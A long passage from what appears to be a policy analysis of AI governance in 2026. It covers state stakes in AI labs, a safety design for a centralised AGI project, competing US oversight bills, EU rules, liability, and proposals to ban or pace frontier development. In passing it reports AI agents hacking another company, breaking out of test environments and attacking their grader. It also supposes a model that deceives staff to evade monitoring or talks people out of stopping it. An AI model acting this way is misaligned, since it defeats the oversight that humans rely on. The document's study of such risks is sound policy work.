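| Partial stake | Mostly private investors | The company, unless the state's shares carry a veto | A gift of shares or money to buy them |
| Merged project | Several companies jointly | One leadership that answers to the government | The companies' agreement and a very large budget |
| Public-private partnership | Private investors | The companies, under a supervising department | Contracts, and public money for security |
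| Soft nationalisation | Private investors | The company, within limits that officials can tighten | Mostly powers it already has |
| Public developer | The state owns one; the others stay private | A public agency, for its own models only | Data centres and expert staff |

Aschenbrenner expected the cloud companies, the laboratories and the government to form a joint venture, which the Pentagon would treat much as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The laboratories would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wanted the Senate to confirm the venture's senior officials, because Congress had known nothing of the Manhattan Project. Private firms could sell civilian products once the danger had passed, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to develop the 707 airliner.

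Most of the officials and specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including people inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running such a project from day to day. The paper therefore proposes a partnership in which private laboratories would do the research under the supervision of the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear secrets. The department would closely watch security, control of the models, and the chain of command.

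Partial stakes have attracted the most political interest, although they give the least control. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates in early June. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part. Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reports that Trump was still pursuing the idea later that month and presented it as a way for Americans to share in the companies' success.

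Soft nationalisation needs no founding moment, because officials can add one restriction at a time. The possible measures fall into four groups:

- **Management.** Officials can monitor a laboratory's daily work, take part in its decisions, or fold its research into defence programmes.
- **Operations.** They can limit large training runs, vet or restrict customers, forbid particular uses, and decide who gets scarce compute.
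- **Security.** They can screen staff and stop them from working for foreign rivals, classify research, set standards for cybersecurity, and require ways to contain a model after release.
- **Money.** They can acquire shares, cap profits or write special taxes for AI companies.

American officials used several of these in 2026. The June directive restricted Anthropic's customers, and the voluntary reviews gave officials some influence over releases. People who forecast soft nationalisation argue that the government mainly wants control over military uses and foreign access, and can get both without the expense and lawsuits of a takeover. The forecast could fail if officials became frightened enough to take over companies despite those obstacles. Even then, state ownership might change little for a company that already needed permission to train models, hire, publish and sell.

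*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper by law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal, proposes that the government own data centres, train models on them and hire the people to do it, while private developers continue their own work. A government with its own models would not depend on the goodwill of one executive, a risk the paper illustrates with Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. Public engineers could also judge contractors' bids and work on problems, such as veterans' benefits, that offer companies little profit. If a dangerous system appeared, Sitaraman and Pascal would rather that public employees in a classified facility encountered it first than executives under pressure to release it.

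They paired this with the kind of regulation that once governed railways. A nineteenth-century railway that also sold coal could ruin a rival coal company by refusing to carry its coal, so American law stopped railways from owning the coal they transported. Similar rules could separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, and require each to serve all customers on equal terms. Critics say such rules would weaken leading American companies against China, and point to the inventions of Bell Labs, the research arm of the AT&T telephone monopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was heavily regulated, and that its regulated profits paid for the laboratory.

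The weakness of this case is the scale of public funding. The Department of Energy's AI initiative, which Sitaraman and Pascal welcomed as a start, had a requested budget of $455 million. Harris and Harris expected the big cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than 600 times as much. A public developer with the smaller budget could test companies' models and build useful services, but it could not train frontier models, which Sitaraman and Pascal consider necessary for the best safety research.

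### Designing a centralised project

If a government centralized AI development in a single project, much would depend on who could stop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a detailed design for such a project without taking a position on whether pursuing one is wise.

The proposal centres on a civilian board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. One model is the board that oversees safety at American nuclear-weapons facilities, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The energy department can reject the nuclear board's advice, but the AI board could refuse permission to train a larger model or to use a new one for research inside the project. It would judge only technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

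The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before anyone in the project used the model, and each time before the model gained access to new systems. For each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. Going ahead would require a supermajority. An audit team would look for faults in the safety work, and a separate group would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that nobody would assess a risk they were also responsible for managing.

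The project would also specify in advance which model abilities must halt work until it has a remedy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants tests that measure the real danger, such as whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through making a biological weapon. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The person who carries out the order to stop would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it.

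The board would decide how much authority AI systems may have over research and would cap how far they may speed it up. If AI made research 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, for example 300 reviewers instead of ten. Without a cap, supervisors would fall behind or start approving work they had not read.

Hastings-Woodhouse would secure the training data centres by cutting them off from outside networks. Harris and Harris would also build them far from cities and keep servers away from the walls, to make it harder to pick up their electromagnetic signals. They would let no one question a model alone once it became persuasive enough. They also insist that defence is hopeless without offensive operations against foreign spies and rival projects. This is a serious drawback of the plan, since a country whose laboratories were attacked might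 well retaliate.

The two designs conflict over speed. Harris and Harris want a large lead over China, partly to gain time for safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so a project that kept its own rules would probably have to pause. A director who had won funding by promising to beat China would find it very hard to announce a pause. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse puts intelligence on foreign progress in a separate office that has no stake in exaggerating that progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had led them to take too many risks. Congress would also have to give the board its veto at the outset, because the leaders of a project already in a race are unlikely to ask for one.

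### Cost, staff and lost competition

Full ownership would be very expensive. Transformer reported that Anthropic was valued at $900 billion in the spring. Compensating its owners at that valuation would take about 90 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion that the White House requested for national defence in the 2026 fiscal year. The government would also have to pay the owners of OpenAI and xAI and buy any new chips. A 51 per cent stake in Anthropic would cost $459 billion. A 5 per cent stake, the size Altman reportedly suggested that companies give, would be worth $45 billion, or about 16 days of defence spending.

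Comparing the compensation with the annual defence budget makes a takeover look somewhat worse than it is, because the government would pay it only once and would receive a valuable company in return. If the government borrowed the $900 billion at 4.5 per cent, the interest would be about $40 billion a year, which Anthropic's revenue could help cover. That revenue would shrink, though, if the state reserved the best models for defence.

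The project would also be expensive to run. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each peaked at 0.4 per cent of national income, or about $100 billion in today's economy. The cloud companies' planned spending for 2025 alone was three times that. Harris and Harris would therefore have private investors cover most of the cost and receive profits from any model the project judged safe to sell. Congress would pay for security, control and oversight. Private funding would make the project affordable, but would also bring back the commercial pressure that state direction was supposed to remove.

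The staffing problem is harder to solve with money. A state that seized a laboratory would get the weights and the buildings, but the researchers could resign. Aschenbrenner accepted that they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom a secure project might exclude, and the June directive had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models. Some staff would welcome a takeover. Jeremie Harris recalls a researcher who drew him aside on a laboratory tour and asked him to recommend nationalisation, though one employee's view is little evidence of how the rest would behave. A partnership that kept existing employers and pay would probably lose fewer people than a takeover, which is another reason its supporters prefer it. The problem would ease as AI did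 more of the research, but the project would then have fewer people able to object to its orders.

Merging the laboratories could also narrow the search for safe methods. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can recognise them. Staff at a rival company may be the only outsiders with the skill to spot a hidden flaw. But a single project would remove some of the pressure to compromise on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its own safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead, and one project with one set of thresholds would not need that exception.

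To restore the lost variety, she proposes giving each safety approach its own team and merging teams only when one line of work looks especially promising. This would preserve different ideas, but the teams would still share a budget and a director, and a group with inconvenient results could not take its work to another employer. The Forethought researchers doubted that a single project would make up for such losses. They tentatively thought centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, and they warned against being very confident of its benefits.

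## The case for private development under public oversight

A government that took over an AI laboratory would have to compensate the owners and then persuade the researchers to stay. Supporters of oversight propose to avoid both problems by leaving development to companies, which would keep their skilled staff and go on paying for chips, while a public body could stop a model.

The argument is mostly about incentives. A company that has spent billions on a model loses income every week it delays release, and its managers know that a competitor may release first. Even honest managers will tend to read an ambiguous test result as permission to go ahead. Officials who earn the same salary whether or not the model is released don't have that incentive. Governments already regulate medicines this way. In the United States, the manufacturer runs and pays for the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration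 decides whether the drug may be sold. But officials can be biased toward delay, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a useful product they held back. Some proposals therefore set deadlines for the regulator's decisions and allow appeals.

"No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The developers accept this in principle. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI wrote that governments must have the final word on rules and safeguards. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, but the blueprint rejects licensing.

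### One model from training to recall

The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass that mark in about 29 days. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue began training such a model, it would have to register with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If it planned to sell in Europe, it would also have to notify the European Commission about that particular model.

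The company then assesses the model against its own published safety framework. The framework has to define which abilities would be dangerous, and it has to cover decisions to use a model internally as well as to release it.

A developer of this size must next hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses, to test its models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the verifier can see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. Unless the secretary steps in, the company decides whether to release the model, and it publishes a report on the model's abilities, restrictions and risks by the time of release.

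Some months later, staff notice that the model has been deceiving them to get around its monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour. If this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the company must report it, as it must with stolen weights or a loss of control. The secretary can then suspend the model's use, release or further development. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Every order must include its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The company can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

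Under these rules, a provisional order could have covered the whole 18-day Fable shutdown of June 2026, but Howard Lutnick would have had to write down what was wrong with the model and what Anthropic needed to fix. He would also have needed to show a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The working cyberweapon David Sacks described might have met that test, but the minor flaws Anthropic described, which other public models could also find, would not have. The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, though an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign access, could perhaps still use export controls.

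A recall works only while the company runs the model on its own servers. Once the company has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep using them, whatever the secretary orders. The bill partly accounts for this by treating the release of an existing model's weights as a substantial modification that requires a new risk assessment, which may be the last useful chance to intervene.

### What the proposals have in common and where they part

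*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three serious bills were before Congress in early December 2026. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's name on it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. Jacobs, Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and let the government block dangerous models.

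The companies' own proposals would give the government less authority. Under OpenAI's, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, would test the most capable models before release. Anthropic's draft bill leaked to Politico in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

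| Proposal | Who decides | When | Standard for stopping a model | Who tests, and who pays | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | The company, unless the commerce secretary issues an order | At any stage, including training | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private verifiers, whom the largest companies hire | The July text displaced some state rules; the revised bill leaves stronger ones alone |
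| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The government | Before release | No approval, no release | Independent verification organisations | Stronger state laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The commerce secretary | Before use inside or outside the company | Unacceptable danger, judged against federal safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal rules are a minimum |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, if the Commerce Department asks | When a risk is imminent | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Registered private evaluators, whom the company may pay | Overrides some state laws |
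| OpenAI's blueprint | The company | After a government test, before release | None, because the tester cannot block | CAISI, with public money; certified private assessors at intervals | Overrides state laws on the same risks |

Much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft concerns its threshold for harm, but the July FRONTIER Act defines catastrophe with the same figures. A more important difference is that if the regulator does nothing, a model stays unreleased under the MONITOR Act but goes on sale under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. OpenAI's blueprint explicitly allows a company to release its model without penalty if CAISI misses its deadline for lack of staff or hardware. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint, concludes that the testing requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.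 OpenAI's worry about delays is also reasonable, since an agency with too few testers could otherwise hold up every new model in the country without finding anything wrong with any of them.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most power, including the power to limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues called it the strongest of the three and considered timing its biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. By METR's figures, the length of software task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every three months. At that pace, it would grow almost sixtyfold in 18 months. Regulators need time to write standards and recruit evaluators, but the models they eventually tested would be much more capable than those they wrote the standards for.

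The clause on state law has caused more trouble than any other. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers (compared in American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI wants Congress to copy the main requirements of these laws into a federal law that overrides them, which is called pre-emption, so that companies face one set of rules. The objection is that a weak federal law could wipe out stronger state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, judged an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal framework yet proposed, but still thought its sweeping pre-emption would leave the country worse off. After the sponsors narrowed that clause, he called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced"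 in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. By December none of the three bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable shift.

### The European rules

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it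 finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

A provider can release a model without a licence from the Commission. After release, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, require safeguards, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, the same as it would owe under the FRONTIER Act for a single violation lasting 600 days at the ordinary rate of $1 million a day. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which several American developers have signed.

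The European law is stricter than OpenAI's blueprint because the regulator can take a model off the market. It is looser than the MONITOR Act because nobody has to approve the model first. Its main weakness is that the Commission can keep a model away from Europeans but can't stop a company in California from training it or using it in the United States.

### Which models to cover

A compute threshold is popular because a company can calculate in advance whether the law will apply to it. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. Developers learn to get more from the same number of operations, and distillation can give a small model some of a large one's abilities with little compute. The models that fall below a fixed threshold therefore become more dangerous each year. The July FRONTIER Act makes this worse, because the Under Secretary may raise the threshold but not lower it. The European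 Commission can change its threshold in either direction and can also designate individual models below it.

A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) regulates models based on their abilities instead of compute. It covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Abilities track the danger more closely than compute does, but a company can't know whether the law applies until somebody has tested the model, and the clause on modification might cover almost any model. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what else the company must do.

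The July FRONTIER Act also sorts companies by size. A developer counts as "very large", and so needs a verifier, only if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. These thresholds spare small firms costs they couldn't bear, but they would also exempt a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing. Without revenue, it wouldn't need a verifier or even a published safety framework. The secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have much less information to base the order on.

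That laboratory is an extreme example of how a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. Thieves can steal its weights, it can escape its developer's control during a test, and it can do the research that produces its successor. Jacobs complained that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". European law offers little help because its obligations mostly apply to models that a company puts on the market. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, and OpenAI would accept periodic assessments of its most capable internal models.

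Checking a model before internal use is harder than checking it before release. A laboratory produces many versions of a model during training, and its engineers use them as they go, so requiring a check of every version would halt ordinary work. Evaluators working inside the company could follow development continuously and ask for a formal test only when a version showed a new ability. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called a similar idea, truly independent monitors inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions.

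### Who should do the testing

People disagree about whether those monitors should be civil servants. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in Trahan's collection that AI changes faster than any rulebook. He would rather have private verifiers compete, with the government holding them responsible for results. Under a provision of this kind in the July bill, a verifier loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the company failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the faults they find.

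A verifier also needs customers, and under the July bill the customer is the company it examines. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied a similar arrangement in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The July bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, but the company would still choose among them. Anthropic's draft only forbids payment that depends on the result. Congress could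 copy the Gujarat design at little cost by having the Under Secretary collect the fees and assign the verifiers.

The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a market for private assessors is necessary. It suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private profession. They could also use classified information about weapons. The main argument against them is that government struggles to hire technical experts. The July bill would not help. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill dropped the earlier draft's $100 million a year and its special pay for these experts. Private auditing will probably come first anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers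 to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. American stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. More than 3,000 firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could pay salaries close to the laboratories' own and update technical standards without waiting for Congress. But it would have few members. If five laboratories shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget and could threaten to withhold it, which no single stockbroker can do. Membership and fees would have to be compulsory, and outsiders would need a majority on the board.

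Whoever does the testing also needs to know how much risk is too much. The July FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Read literally, this could allow a model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, which is close to a year of the world's output. The expected cost of that disaster is $100 billion, so the benefits would outweigh it. Aviation regulators instead require that a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, however profitable the route. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI nearly that precisely, but a ceiling on the risk would still be safer than a comparison with benefits, because a company that expected enormous profits could use the comparison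 to justify almost any risk.

### A court order or an agency order

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. Shakeel Hashim (2026), the editor of Transformer, argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this requirement might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He thought the company had put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, gave Anthropic some credit, arguing that a test courts can enforce is worth more than voluntary principles.

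There is a good case for requiring a judge's approval before the government shuts down a company's AI product. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the Trump administration's "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for national-security risk (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If officials had to convince a judge, they could not shut down a product with an unexplained letter. Review need not take long, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours and, in an emergency, before hearing the other side.

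The bigger obstacle is proof, because the department would have to show that a huge harm was both foreseeable and imminent, and the company would usually have the best evidence. Some dangers also never become imminent in the ordinary sense. A model that slowly takes over its developer's research might not threaten anyone on a particular day until it was too late to act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that a bipartisan bill from July would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of any system it considered capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

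The July FRONTIER Act's compromise seems better than either. Officials can issue an order based on a preliminary judgement, but it expires unless they can support it, and they have to defend it before a judge if the company objects. A wrongly accused company would lose several weeks of sales, but if officials had to wait for proof and the danger was real, the delay would harm other people.

### Liability and capture

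A regulator's order can prevent only the harms that the regulator foresees. Liability, the duty to compensate victims, gives a company a reason to look for dangers that officials have missed. It also covers harms far below the 50-death threshold. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a business could recover its losses from the developer if an AI agent damaged its systems. In October a House Democrat circulated a separate draft that would make such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint doesn't develop the principle. Without a workable standard, a court would have to decide from scratch what a careful developer would have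 done.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $900 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $9 trillion in damage. The expected harm to everyone else is $9 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $900 million, a tenth of that. Its shareholders would rationally spend too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but probably no insurer could cover $9 trillion. For risks of that size, regulators have to rely mainly on the power to stop a model.

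The most serious objection to oversight is regulatory capture, meaning that the companies may end up controlling the overseer. Laboratories employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and an official who hopes to work for a laboratory has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Oversight of AI depends on the same division of labour, in which the company has the technical knowledge and the agency has the legal authority.

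Companies are already helping to write the rules. Mark Neely, an adviser on AI governance, observed that regulated firms tend to set standards they can meet. Overly heavy rules can also favor large developers, because a company with billions in revenue can afford a licensing process that would ruin a new competitor. The economist Samuel Hammond, another supporter of the July bill, praised it for regulating only the handful of companies at the frontier. This approach addresses the concern about new competitors, but not the frontier companies' influence over the rules.

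Several features of the bills would make capture harder. The July FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry. State attorneys general could receive companies' safety reports and sue over violations, so a friendly official in Washington could not protect a company alone. Private lawsuits would have a similar effect. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could rotate between companies every few years, as bank examiners do, before they start to see the staff as colleagues. If a single federal body did all the testing, displaced state law and had the sole right to sue, a company would have to win over only that body.

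## The case for slowing or halting development

Oversight works only if regulators can keep up with the models they test. People who want to slow or halt AI development doubt that regulators can, and many think developers have fallen behind too. They want to gain time by limiting the technology, but they disagree about what to limit. Public debate often treats three different proposals as one. A ban on superintelligence would forbid companies from building it until scientists knew how to do so safely. Pacing would let AI improve, but at a limited rate. A moratorium on data centres would stop construction of the buildings that house AI chips.

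### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty showing how a ban might work (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, had just argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human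 extinction.

The case for slowing or halting development starts from how developers make AI. Instead of writing a model's goals line by line, they adjust billions or trillions of weights until the model behaves well, and nobody can read those weights well enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. People can correct today's models when they misbehave, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could prevent them from doing so, and they might never recover from the first serious failure. Scher and colleagues add that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

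The main disagreement is whether safety research can catch up while companies keep building AI. Amodei thinks it can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. MIRI's researchers reply that developers still can't solve much easier problems, such as stopping jailbreaks.

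The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The prohibition would start at a hundredth of the level at which the July FRONTIER Act begins to regulate models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. MIRI considered it possible to build superintelligence with only 10²⁰ operations, which a single H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, could perform in about 27 hours. It didn't set the limit that low because no government could enforce it.

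Enforcing the treaty would depend on finding the chips. Owners of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen such chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster couldn't easily break the main rule. But it would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, and for runs of that size the treaty would rely much more on owners to report themselves.

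MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes what officials would do day to day. A developer that wanted to train a mid-sized model would send its code, data and compute plans to a new international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the body's staff could examine the model at intervals and pause training if something alarmed them. Other staff would track chips from the factory onwards, carry out inspections at short notice and protect whistleblowers. The body's director could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

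The ban would begin when states adopted the treaty, which might follow a crisis or a surge of public alarm but would not depend on any particular event. Scher and colleagues expect that the ban might have to last for decades. Lifting it would require the United States and China to agree, but either could withdraw with 12 months' notice, so the ban could end within about a year.

Developers could still make progress under a fixed compute limit by finding better training methods. If those methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after four years a training run at the limit could match one that needs 81 times as much compute today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and faster chips. These restrictions are its most intrusive part, and American courts would probably be hostile to them because scientific papers are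 speech. They are also the part that later events have weakened most, because the treaty was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, and by late 2026 models were doing a growing share of that research. A secret project would now start with far more capable AI assistants than it would have had when MIRI published the draft.

### Pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if a slowdown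 ever becomes necessary, so signing did not commit anyone to slowing down now.

The employees turned to the government because their companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so each keeps going. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. The companies can't easily write such a rule themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) nevertheless urged them to negotiate a pacing framework at once, with independent checks, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

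Amodei gave his own reasons that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because models were helping build their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in pausing in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

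His November essay proposes a law with five parts. Three of them, covering risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, resemble the oversight bills. The other two, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, deal with speed. One would block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security. The other would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

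The waiting period limits the use of AI in AI research but not training compute. Officials would have to record when each model finished training, decide whether it was significantly more capable than the last, and check what the company's researchers were using it for. Each wait would start with a new model and end on a fixed date. In theory this is a good way to prevent a runaway, because the time between generations of AI could not be shorter than the wait.

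Companies would continue their research during the wait using the previous model, which may be only slightly worse. They could also improve their models in steps too small to count as significant, or label their work as safety research, which Anthropic's version of the rule exempts and which often makes a model more useful too.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Their example company starts at 64 per cent and would move most of that compute to serving customers and to safety work, with independent auditors verifying the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs such audits, because a company could do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. However, a cap on the share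 does not limit total compute. If the example company cut its research share from 64 to 15 per cent and then increased its number of chips to 4.3 times the original, it would have as much research compute as before.

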